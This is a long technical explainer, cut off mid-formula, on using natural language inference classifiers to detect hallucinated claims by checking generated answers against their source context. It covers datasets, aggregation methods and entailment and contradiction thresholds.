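# Natural language inference models as hallucination detectors: entailment and contradiction thresholds on context-answer pairs

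## What entailment classifiers are and how they came to check generated text

A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Computational linguists developed such models mainly to test how well machines handle meaning. Developers have since put them to work as hallucination detectors. A hallucination, in this sense, is a passage of machine-written text that the source text does not support, such as a wrong date in a summary or a detail in an answer that appears nowhere in the document. With the source in first place and the generated text in second, a low estimate of entailment is a warning, and nobody has to write a model answer for comparison. (SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, two other detection methods, also use NLI models, but to compare several sampled answers with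 each other, which needs no context and is a different use.)

### Three labels and a loose notion of entailment

NLI researchers call the first text the premise and the second the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators an example that covers all three labels. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the caption gives neither the dogs' age nor their reason for running. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. The order of the two texts matters. Swapping them in the first pair changes the label from entailment to neutral, because animals outdoors need not be dogs.

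The standard definition comes from a series of shared tests that began in 2005 under PASCAL, a research network. In *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a text T entails a hypothesis H when a person who reads T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". That is weaker than logical entailment, which requires H to hold in every possible case where T holds. One example in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) is a news sentence about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The organisers accepted the hypothesis that he died in 1993, although in theory he could have survived until 1994. They were stricter about completeness, and a pair fails if any part of the hypothesis goes beyond the text.

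In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues distinguish textual entailment from logical entailment. "There are Algerians in Paris" textually entails "There are Algerians in France", though the inference depends on knowing that Paris is in France. A report that most passengers survived a crash textually entails that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone had lived would normally have written so, but it doesn't logically entail this. Conversely, a tautology follows logically from any text, but no reader would infer one from an unrelated sentence.

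This looseness can help or hurt a hallucination detector. An answer that gives "France" where the context has "Paris" should pass. An answer that reports deaths where the context mentions only that most people survived is riskier, but a model that has learned the task well will pass it too. It is less clear how often models learn such cases. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from the wording, from implied ones, which need a further step of reasoning or background knowledge. It finds that most NLI benchmarks contain a disproportionate share of explicit entailments.

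The labels record something close to a vote among readers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this purely descriptive approach entailment "by democracy". Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for about a tenth of their pairs, and all five agreed on 58% of those pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was lowest for neutral at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

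### From two texts to three probabilities

Some earlier neural classifiers turned each text into a vector on its own and compared the vectors afterwards. Since BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, the usual design joins the texts. The premise, a separator and the hypothesis enter the encoder as one sequence, so that each word of one text can affect how the encoder represents each word of the other. The encoder returns a vector for the pair, and a final layer converts it into three scores, z_E, z_N and z_C. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction:

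p_E = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C))

The formulas for p_N and p_C have the same form, and the three probabilities always sum to 1. For example, scores of 3, 1 and −1 give p_E = 0.867, p_N = 0.117 and p_C = 0.016. p_E estimates how likely "entailment" is to be the right label for the pair, not what fraction of the hypothesis the premise covers, so 0.9 is not the correct p_E for an answer with nine supported details and one invented one.

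### What the training sets teach

Five English collections matter most here. Bowman and colleagues' corpus, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs, with hypotheses that about 2,500 crowdworkers wrote for photo captions. It was large enough to make neural networks competitive at the task for the first time. Using captions also solved a problem of reference. A report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of one sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same event. Because each SNLI pair was based on a single photo, annotators could assume that both sentences did.

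Captions rarely involve time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI to fill that gap. MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Its premises, like SNLI's, are mostly single sentences.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) brought in factual claims and encyclopedic evidence. Annotators checked 185,445 claims against Wikipedia and marked each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, labels that correspond roughly to those of NLI. The correspondence is weakest for contradiction. FEVER's guidelines put the claim "Shakira is Canadian" under not enough information when the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were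 told not to use their world knowledge. SNLI's instructions, by contrast, invited annotators to use what they knew about the world. A model's p_C therefore depends in part on the definition of contradiction in its training data, which matters when setting a threshold for p_C.

The other two sets target known weaknesses. Nie, Williams and colleagues built ANLI, described in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), by asking people to write hypotheses that would fool a current model and then retraining the model on the results. Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples with premises of several sentences. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored about 91% on MultiNLI in 2019 after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, but 31% on ANLI's test set, where chance is 33%. The score was low partly because the annotators had selected test items that fooled models of this kind. Still, adding ANLI and FEVER to the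 training data raised it only to 54%.

VitaminC is a dataset for training classifiers to be sensitive to small changes in the premise. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected Wikipedia revisions that alter a fact and paired both versions with the same claim. In one example, a revision changes Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the first version supports the claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million units and the second refutes it. A classifier trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in 56% of such cases, and adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%. The dataset is still used in research on numerical claims. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) counts 488,904 pairs in it and finds that about 47% of the real revisions change a number.

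### Faithful, true, contradicted, added

An NLI detector checks faithfulness, meaning agreement with the supplied text, rather than truth. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news article about the choice of Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London. One machine-written summary dated the election to 2016. The date is right, but the article does not give it, so the detail is factual but unfaithful, and a detector should flag it. Conversely, a summary that repeats a mistake in its source is faithful.

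Researchers disagree about whether such additions should be flagged. Maynez and colleagues argue that background knowledge can improve a summary and that true additions are acceptable. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, count a summary as inconsistent if it adds new information, even if the information is accurate. An NLI model with only the source as its premise cannot apply the more lenient rule, because it has no way to tell a true addition from a false one.

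An unsupported answer either contradicts its source or adds to it. If a document reports an earthquake in 2020, an answer that dates it to 2015 contradicts the document, and an answer that includes a flood the document never mentions adds to it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), which gives this example, calls the first an intrinsic hallucination and the second an extrinsic hallucination, the usual terms in the literature. These terms do not always match the NLI labels. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic when it misuses material from the source, whether or not the source contradicts the result. One of their systems wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor but does not confirm that he ever held it, so an NLI annotator could reasonably choose neutral.

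Additions were by far the more common fault in that 2020 study. Across four summarisers and 500 BBC articles, between 63% and 72% of the one-sentence summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, and between 17% and 20% contained an intrinsic one. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also false. These rates come from summarisers that present-day language models have long since replaced, and from a dataset in which even 73% of the journalists' own summaries contained extrinsic material.

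### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector flags an answer when its score crosses a threshold. Suppose it examines 200 answers, of which 170 are supported and 30 are not. This 85% share of supported answers matches the figure Laban and colleagues give for the test data of Kryściński and colleagues, whose experiment is discussed below.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsupported answers | 18 | 12 (misses) | 30 |
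| Supported answers | 17 (false alarms) | 153 | 170 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 18 of 35, or 51%. Recall is the share of unsupported answers that the detector catches, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Plain accuracy is 171 of 200, or 85.5%, but a detector that never flags anything would reach 85%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on unsupported and supported answers. It is 75% here (the mean of 60% and 90%) and 50% for the detector that never flags.

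All of these figures change with the threshold except AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the answers. AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one unsupported and one supported answer (5,100 pairs in the example) in which the detector scores the unsupported answer as more suspect, with ties counting half. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5. A detector with a high AUC can still perform badly if the threshold is poorly chosen.

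### The first attempts

When the PASCAL organisers introduced the entailment task in 2005, they proposed using it to check a machine's answers to questions. In their example, a text about a visit to Peugeot's car factory should entail the candidate answer that Peugeot manufactures cars. Tests on text from neural generators came later, and the early results were poor.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried to use NLI to choose the best of several candidate summaries of a news article. They scored each summary sentence by its highest p_E against any single source sentence, then averaged these scores over the summary. In a validation sample of 107 articles, each with at least one correct and one incorrect candidate, the summariser's first choice was incorrect 42.1% of the time. Reranking with BERT, trained on MultiNLI, cut this to 28.0%.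 With four older NLI models, the rate ranged from 38.3% to 51.4%, and the worst did no better than random choice. On separate test articles, reranking with one of the older models, ESIM, raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%.

That last figure is weak evidence that the method does harm, because it comes from only 100 articles, of which 11 got a better summary and 14 a worse one. The team's BERT model was also unavailable for that evaluation. Their other experiment is more telling. Given a source sentence with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, BERT chose the incorrect one in 35.9% of 373 cases and ESIM in 32.4%, compared with 16.1% for people. In one case, the source said that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection. All five models gave at least 96% probability of entailment to an incorrect version saying the home "was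 built for inspection". Falke and colleagues suggested that the models made these errors because they had not been trained on newswire and because NLI models tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) gave a BERT classifier a whole news article as premise and one summary sentence as hypothesis. On 503 pairs that they had labelled themselves, its balanced accuracy was 51.5% after training on MultiNLI and 52.1% after training on FEVER, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their own model, FactCC, reached 74.2% with the same architecture but was trained on about a million artificial examples. They made these by paraphrasing sentences from news articles or by corrupting them with negations and swapped names, numbers and pronouns. They attributed the difference in accuracy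 to the gap between news and the older training sets, and to errors peculiar to neural summarisers.

Kryściński and colleagues trained both NLI baselines themselves, first removing every neutral example to match their two-way task. Laban and colleagues are therefore not quite right to cite the 52% as the result of "out-of-the-box" NLI models. The training data contained no labelled examples of hypotheses that merely add information, so the result is weak evidence against an ordinary three-way model.

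Maynez and colleagues did use a three-way model, a larger BERT trained on MultiNLI, and their 2020 results were more encouraging. The model's entailment probability had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with less than 0.2 for ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. When they used the model to choose among the four systems' summaries, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. They also pointed out that a summariser could easily game such a score by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always entails.

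By 2021 Laban and colleagues had explained the early failures differently, arguing that researchers had given whole documents to models trained on sentences. Their method, which compares pairs of sentences and learns how to combine the scores, reached 74.4% balanced accuracy across six datasets. Their explanation fits the baselines of Kryściński and colleagues better than the results of Falke and colleagues, who had already worked sentence by sentence and still found models that could not distinguish a house built for a prime minister from one built for inspection.

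## How a context and an answer become a score

A system takes several steps to get from the raw texts to a decision to flag an answer, and each step can introduce errors. Not every system takes all of them. If the answer is only a few words long, the system first merges it with the question to make a full statement. It then splits the answer into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and the context into chunks short enough for the NLI model. The model scores pairs of chunks and claims, and a formula reduces those scores to one number.

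Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, sets out a recent version. A prompted language model extracts claims c_1 to c_n from the answer. For each claim c_j, a similarity search finds the closest passage e_j in the context. DeBERTa-v3-large, a later encoder in the line of BERT, then supplies p_E for the pair. The hallucination score is

1 − (1/n) × [p_E(e_1, c_1) + … + p_E(e_n, c_n)]

so an answer whose claims all have a high p_E scores close to 0.

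### Why "1998" is a poor hypothesis

A hypothesis has to be a statement that a reader could judge true or false, and "1998" on its own is not a statement. An NLI model will still return three probabilities for it, because the softmax always produces them, but they cannot show whether the answer fits the question. Suppose a context says that a company opened in 1998 and sold its first shares in 2004. "1998" correctly answers the question of when the company opened, but not when it first sold shares. If the system leaves the question out, the model receives the same two texts in both cases and gives them the same score.

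Names raise the same problem. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) gives an example in which a question-answering (QA) system was asked which naval base fell to the Normans and answered "Dyrrachium". The source sentence does mention Dyrrachium, but it describes an important naval base that "fell again to Byzantine hands". When the question and answer were combined into the statement "The naval base Dyrrachium fell to the Normans", the NLI model rejected it.

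Chen and colleagues call this step question conversion. They trained T5-3B, a text-to-text model with three billion parameters, to turn a question and its answer into a statement, using about 86,000 examples. The conversion is often simple, as when "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?" and "Ted Danson" become "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place." It is harder for questions such as "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?", where an older rule-based converter replaced "who" with the answer and produced nonsense. The trained model correctly put the answer at the end.

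The converter also made mistakes that could mislead a detector. Asked how old the vice president of the United States is, the QA system answered "Mike Pence". The converter turned this into "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which a context from that time could well entail even though the answer doesn't address the question. For a long question about Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party, the converter copied the question's first sentence and left out the answer, so the model would have checked the questioner's statement instead of the system's.

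Answers in full sentences need less of this treatment, but a reply such as "Yes, in most states" still depends entirely on its question.

### A premise that can stand alone

Chen and colleagues give three reasons against using the full context as the premise. A model trained on single-sentence premises may not transfer well to long ones. Long premises also require extra skills, such as working out what each pronoun refers to. Finally, a person would find it hard to check the model's output, since the evidence could be anywhere in the context.

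A single sentence avoids these problems but often depends on the sentences around it for its meaning. The sentence that contains "Ted Danson" begins "The series focuses on Eleanor Shellstrop", and only an earlier sentence names the series. Decontextualization rewrites such a sentence to keep its meaning on its own, here by changing "The series" to "The series The Good Place". Chen and colleagues trained a second T5-3B model to do this on about 11,000 examples. When it failed, it had usually missed a substitution. In one case it left unchanged "The work, which is attributed to the ancient Chinese military strategist Sun Tzu", and the NLI model rejected the correct claim that Sun Tzu wrote *The Art of War* because the premise didn't name the book.

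Chen and colleagues tested question conversion and decontextualization by running an NLI model trained on MultiNLI over five QA datasets, with and without each step. Converted questions worked better than the raw question followed by the answer. Decontextualized sentences worked better on average than either the original sentence or the full context. But the full context was the better premise on two of the datasets, which suggests that a single sentence sometimes leaves out evidence needed to verify the claim.

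Later systems choose the premise in other ways. Cherif uses similarity search to select a passage and doesn't rewrite it. This takes only one NLI call per claim, but a claim the context supports gets a low score if the search picks a passage that is on the right topic but lacks the supporting fact. The detector in *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) compares each answer sentence with every retrieved document and keeps the highest p_E.

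### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Chen and colleagues also used the conversion steps to create training data. They had a QA system answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with Wikipedia passages. They then converted each answer into a premise-hypothesis pair, labeled "entailed" if the answer was correct and "not entailed" if it was wrong. They mixed the resulting pairs, about 191,000, with an equal number from MultiNLI, after merging its neutral and contradiction labels into one. A model trained this way has no separate p_C, so it cannot distinguish an answer that contradicts the context from one that adds to it.

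On their own, NLI models trained only on MultiNLI or FEVER were poor at verifying answers. Models trained with the new QA pairs did about as well as the QA system's confidence score, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

Chen and colleagues then examined 300 cases in which their best NLI model disagreed with the datasets' answer keys, 100 from each of three datasets. In 67 of them, the answer was correct but the premise did not support it. One question was who developed the central processing unit, and the answer in the key was John von Neumann. According to the premise, von Neumann distributed a paper entitled *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, but there is no mention of a processor. The model rejected the answer, which counts as an error against the key, but a faithfulness detector should reject answers that the premise does not support.

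These cases were common in datasets that paired questions with retrieved documents. They made up 42 of the 100 errors in TriviaQA and 23 in Natural Questions, but only 2 in SQuAD 2.0, whose annotators had the supporting text in front of them. These are shares of the model's errors, so they don't measure how often QA systems are right for the wrong reason. Because such cases occur, an answer key is a poor way to evaluate a faithfulness detector. The training pairs are also flawed, since every correct answer was labeled "entailed" whether or not its premise supported it.

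In another 31 cases, the context contained the evidence, but the sentence chosen as the premise did not. For example, the premise "Roxette are a Swedish pop rock duo" does not support the claim that Roxette sang "It Must Have Been Love", but a later sentence in the same context lists the song among the hits. In a faithfulness detector, this choice of premise causes a false alarm. The two rewriting models accounted for only 18 of the 300 errors.

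### When the question takes the place of the context

Some systems pair the wrong texts. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) study language models that answer questions about films from a list of retrieved facts. They compare their own detector, which does not use NLI, with six baselines, including one called "NLI contradiction". According to the formula in their appendix, this baseline takes the question as premise and the answer as hypothesis, and uses p_C as the hallucination score, without using the retrieved facts.

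An answer can rarely contradict a question, because a question contains almost no claims. For "What genre is the movie Titanic?", an NLI model should label both "Romance" and "Western" as neutral. The prompt also told the language models to return only names, without explanation, so the hypothesis was as short as "1998". The baseline's AUC was 0.574 on answers from Llama 2 and 0.504, barely better than chance, on answers from Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues' own detector reached 0.834 and 0.853, respectively.

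The main text of their paper instead describes the baseline as comparing the prediction with a reference answer. Neither version checks the answer against the context, so the low figures are not evidence against NLI detectors that do. A fair baseline would have used the retrieved facts as the premise and a converted statement as the hypothesis. The facts would probably have been rewritten into sentences from entries such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001".

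### The pair matrix

An answer of several sentences needs several comparisons. The method of Laban and colleagues, SummaC, splits the document into M chunks and the summary into N, which in the standard version are all single sentences. It then runs the NLI model on every combination. The resulting M × N table of p_E values is the pair matrix. (Laban and colleagues also tried other labels and larger chunks.) Their worked example has four document sentences and three summary sentences:

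| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The second document sentence supports the first summary sentence, and the third document sentence supports the second summary sentence. No document sentence supports the last summary sentence, which is an error. When Laban and colleagues gave the same model the whole document and the whole summary as a single pair, it returned a p_E of 0.91, which gave no sign of the error.

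Taking the highest value in each column assumes that the evidence for a summary sentence is in one chunk. If a summary sentence combines facts from two document sentences, neither may entail it alone, so the column maximum can be low even though the summary is faithful. The matrix is also slower to compute. On news articles averaging 33 sentences, SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute on one graphics card, compared with 6,200 for a model that read each document whole.

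### Mean or minimum

The column maxima still have to become one score. SummaC's simpler version, which Laban and colleagues call zero-shot because it needs no training beyond that of the NLI model, takes their mean:

(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

The summary passes at a threshold of 0.5, which is only illustrative because Laban and colleagues tuned a threshold for each dataset. If the score is instead the minimum of the same three values, 0.04, the summary fails. *The Semantic Illusion* subtracts this minimum from 1 to get a hallucination score, which would be 0.96 for this summary. Cherif's formula would give 0.33, assuming the similarity search found the best document sentence each time.

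Taking the mean makes faithfulness a matter of degree, so well-supported sentences can make up for an unsupported one. A single invented sentence is easier to miss in a longer answer because more supported sentences offset it. If p_E is 1 for each supported sentence and 0 for the invented one, the mean is 0.75 with three supported sentences and 0.90 with nine.

Taking the minimum gives an answer the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. This matches the strict PASCAL rule on completeness, but it requires the NLI model to be right about every sentence. If the model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of supported sentences, and these errors are independent, a fully supported answer has a 14% chance of a false alarm with three sentences and a 40% chance with ten.

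Laban and colleagues tested both rules on their six summarisation datasets in 2021. The mean reached 72.1% balanced accuracy and the minimum 68.8%. The maximum, which passes a summary if even one of its sentences has support, did slightly better than the minimum, at 69.1%. One supported sentence doesn't make a summary faithful, so the ranking probably reflects noise in the scores and labels as much as the merits of the rules.

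Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for the cause in the labels. Most benchmarks have one human label for each summary, and annotators are supposed to reject a summary if any sentence lacks support. Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight language models judge each sentence in four benchmarks, then compared the human labels with the mean and the minimum of those judgements. The labels correlated better with the mean for all five models on HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. The researchers also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful", and found that 61 were unfaithful.

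If annotators accept a good summary despite one bad sentence, a detector that averages sentence scores will match their labels more often without being any better at finding unsupported text. The two clearest cases, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, both have weaknesses. The "faithful" half of HaluEval consists of reference summaries, so those labels reflect how the dataset was assembled at least as much as what readers thought. In a sample from AggreFact-Other, the annotator could not judge 54% of the sentences, many of which were fragments produced by the sentence splitter.

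AggreFact-CNN is the closest to Laban and colleagues' test data, since it draws on three of the same six datasets. It shows little evidence of bias, as only 2% of its "faithful" summaries had a sentence that all five models flagged. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 60% of the labels on this benchmark followed an averaging rule, and the mean's advantage in correlation was still only 0.03, so a small gap does not rule out the bias. Lenient labels may explain part of the mean's lead in SummaC, but errors by the NLI model, which hurt the minimum more, are at least as plausible a cause.

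The minimum sentence score suits a user who wants to know whether an answer contains anything unsupported, but it produces more false alarms. A system can instead show the score of each sentence, which avoids choosing how to combine the scores and lets the reader see which sentence failed.

### A learned way to combine the scores

Both rules start from the column maximum, which a single freak score can distort. SummaC's second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It first counts how many values fall into each of H equal bins between 0 and 1. With five bins, the columns of the example become these histograms:

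| | Under 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summary sentence 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summary sentence 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Summary sentence 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A convolution layer then turns each histogram into one number. Because the layer is exactly as wide as the histogram, the operation amounts to a weighted sum, with one learned weight for each bin and the same weights for every summary sentence:

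s_j = w_1 h_1j + w_2 h_2j + … + w_H h_Hj

Here h_kj is the number of document sentences whose p_E for summary sentence j falls in bin k. The first two summary sentences have almost the same maximum p_E, but the first can get a different score because another document sentence partly supports it. The final score is the mean of the s_j, so good sentences can still make up for a bad one in SummaC-Conv.

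Laban and colleagues used 50 bins and learned the weights from 10,000 of Kryściński and colleagues' artificial examples, without changing the NLI model. Average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 66.4% on Maynez and colleagues' data but fell from 70.4% to 64.7% on Falke and colleagues' data. The method is also harder to interpret, since no single document sentence accounts for a low score. Because the bins hold counts, adding irrelevant sentences to a document can change a summary's score even when its support stays the same.

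### Sentences or extracted claims

SummaC splits text into sentences, which is easy and leaves the wording unchanged, but a sentence can contain several facts. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model break 4,903 summary sentences into their smallest checkable parts, they got 4.7 parts per sentence. Annotators had marked one sentence as faithful that was correct except for citing Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. A single p_E for the whole sentence can easily hide such an error. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error of this kind, in which a system does not split a compound statement and accepts it on evidence for only part of it.

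Atomic claims, which each state one fact, are meant to prevent this. "Eleanor, whom Kristen Bell plays, wakes up in the afterlife" becomes "Kristen Bell plays Eleanor" and "Eleanor wakes up in the afterlife". A language model usually has to extract the claims, because each one needs its missing names and verbs filled in, and the extraction can change what the answer says.

Two manual checks suggest that gross errors are now rare. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reviewed how it had split 120 passages into claims and found problems in 11. In five the meaning had drifted slightly, in three the split was incomplete, in two a pronoun still referred to something outside the claim, and in one a claim was uninformative. Correcting these splits changed the affected passages' scores by 0.07 on average. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form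 Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims and found one that misreported the original answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text.

A claim that begins with an unresolved "he" may fail against a context that supports it, and a claim whose meaning changed during extraction can wrongly pass or fail. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends dropping any extracted claim that the original sentence does not support, so that claims the extractor invented do not lower the answer's score. For one extraction method, this removed an average of 1.2 claims out of 43.5. The filter cannot restore statements that the extractor left out, so those go unchecked.

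*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, an extractor that produces a claim only when it has high confidence in how to interpret the text. This lowers the risk of testing the wrong claim, but ambiguous sentences may then go unchecked. Prompt wording also affects extraction. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes another extraction system, reports that using a different prompt for each language model had created gaps of up to 0.14 in its measure of extraction quality.

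It is less clear whether finer claims make the final verdict more accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some earlier studies found improvements and others found declines. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the idea by splitting each claim into two to four atomic facts and accepting it only if the document supported them all. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, specialised checkers gave mixed results, and the cost rose two to four times. The paper recommended not splitting claims until doing so brought a clear benefit.

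Later research has tried to identify when splitting text into smaller claims helps. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) shows in experiments that a given checker does not always judge the smallest claims most accurately. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that splitting improves accuracy when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. With coarse evidence or noisy verdicts, splitting can leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. For an NLI detector, the choice of claims and the choice of chunks therefore depend on each other, and precise claims are of little use if the premise is a loosely related passage.

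Splitting sentences into finer claims also affects the mean and minimum scores. At 4.7 claims per sentence, a three-sentence answer yields about 14 claims, so one invented detail lowers the mean by only about 0.07. With the minimum, the same 5% error rate as before, applied to each claim, would give a fully supported answer a 51% chance of a false alarm.

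## What an entailment threshold and a contradiction threshold each decide

After a system has chosen its claims and chunks, it gets three probabilities for each pair and has to make one decision from them. The scores described so far mostly used p_E. A detector can instead use p_C, or use both, and the choice mainly affects claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts.

### Four rules and where they disagree

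Four rules are common, with cutoffs t, u, d and r that the developer chooses:

- The entailment rule flags a claim if p_E < t.
- The contradiction rule flags a claim if p_C > u.
- The difference rule flags a claim if p_E − p_C < d.
- The ratio rule flags a claim if p_E / (p_E + p_C) < r.

The entailment rule flags an answer when p_E < t. Because the three probabilities sum to 1, this is the same as p_N + p_C > 1 − t, so neutral probability counts toward a flag just as contradiction probability does. The contradiction rule flags an answer when p_C > u, which is the same as p_E + p_N < 1 − u, so neutral probability counts against a flag, as entailment probability does.

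The ratio score leaves neutral out altogether. Dividing p_E by p_E + p_C cancels the shared denominator of the softmax formula, and z_N disappears:

p_E / (p_E + p_C) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_C − z_E))

The difference score does depend on neutral:

p_E − p_C = (1 − p_N) × (2 × ratio score − 1)

A high p_N pulls the difference towards 0 but never changes its sign. With d = 0 and r = 0.5, both rules flag a claim exactly when p_C is larger than p_E. At other cutoffs they can disagree. With d = 0.3, for example, the difference rule flags every claim with a p_N above 0.7, because the difference cannot exceed 1 − p_N. The ratio score can still take almost any value, even when p_N is 0.99.

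Suppose a context says that a company was founded in 2018 and went public in 2023. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The cutoff is 0 for the difference rule and 0.5 for the other rules.

| Claim | p_E | p_N | p_C | Difference | Ratio | Rules that flag it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Founded in 2018 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.99 | none |
| Public since 2021 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | −0.87 | 0.03 | all four |
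| Employs 400 people | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.57 | entailment only |
| Founded in 2018 by two engineers | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.86 | entailment only |

At these cutoffs, the contradiction rule is the most lenient and the entailment rule is the strictest. If p_C is above 0.5, it is larger than p_E, so the difference and ratio rules also flag the claim. If p_C is larger than p_E, then p_E is below 0.5, so the entailment rule flags the claim too. When p_N is above 0.5, the entailment rule flags every claim and the contradiction rule flags none.

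The claim about 400 employees passes the difference and ratio rules only because its entailment probability, 0.04, is slightly higher than its contradiction probability, 0.03. If the two values were swapped, the ratio would be 0.43 and both rules would flag the claim. A contradiction threshold of 0.02 would flag both additions in the table, but it would depend on the model reliably distinguishing a p_C of 0.01 from one of 0.03.

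### Reasons to discount neutral

Leaving neutral out can help when a system pools evidence from several sentences. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, check scientific claims against five retrieved sentences. They weight each sentence's p_E and p_C by its relevance, add them up and compute the ratio score from the two sums. Suppose one sentence clearly supports the claim, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the other four are off topic, with 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. With equal weights, the mean p_E is only 0.20, but the ratio is 0.95. (Taking the highest p_E, as SummaC does, also solves this problem and keeps neutral in play.)

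The method has trouble with claims that none of the sentences address. It labels a claim "Support" if the ratio is at least 0.52, "Contradict" if it is at most 0.48, and "Not Enough Evidence" in between. The claim about 400 employees, at 0.57, would count as supported. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues chose 0.52 after trying values from 0.50 to 0.90 on 166 claims. The evidence either supported or contradicted all of these claims, so "Not Enough Evidence" always counted as an error, which favoured a low threshold. About half of their 2,035 test claims belonged in the "Not Enough Evidence" category.

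An NLI model can also class faithful text as neutral. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that reads that American pancakes resemble Scotch ones and replies, "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". Annotators called this faithful, although the source doesn't mention what the speaker loves. In the paper's data, about 2,700 faithful texts had a p_E near 0, and the model classed almost all of them as neutral. Nearly all the texts it classed as contradictions were unfaithful, so a high p_C was a more reliable sign of unfaithfulness than a low p_E.

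### What each kind of mistake costs

The right cutoff depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that an answer is unsupported. Passing the answer has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_miss and C_false are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss, which rearranges to

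p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

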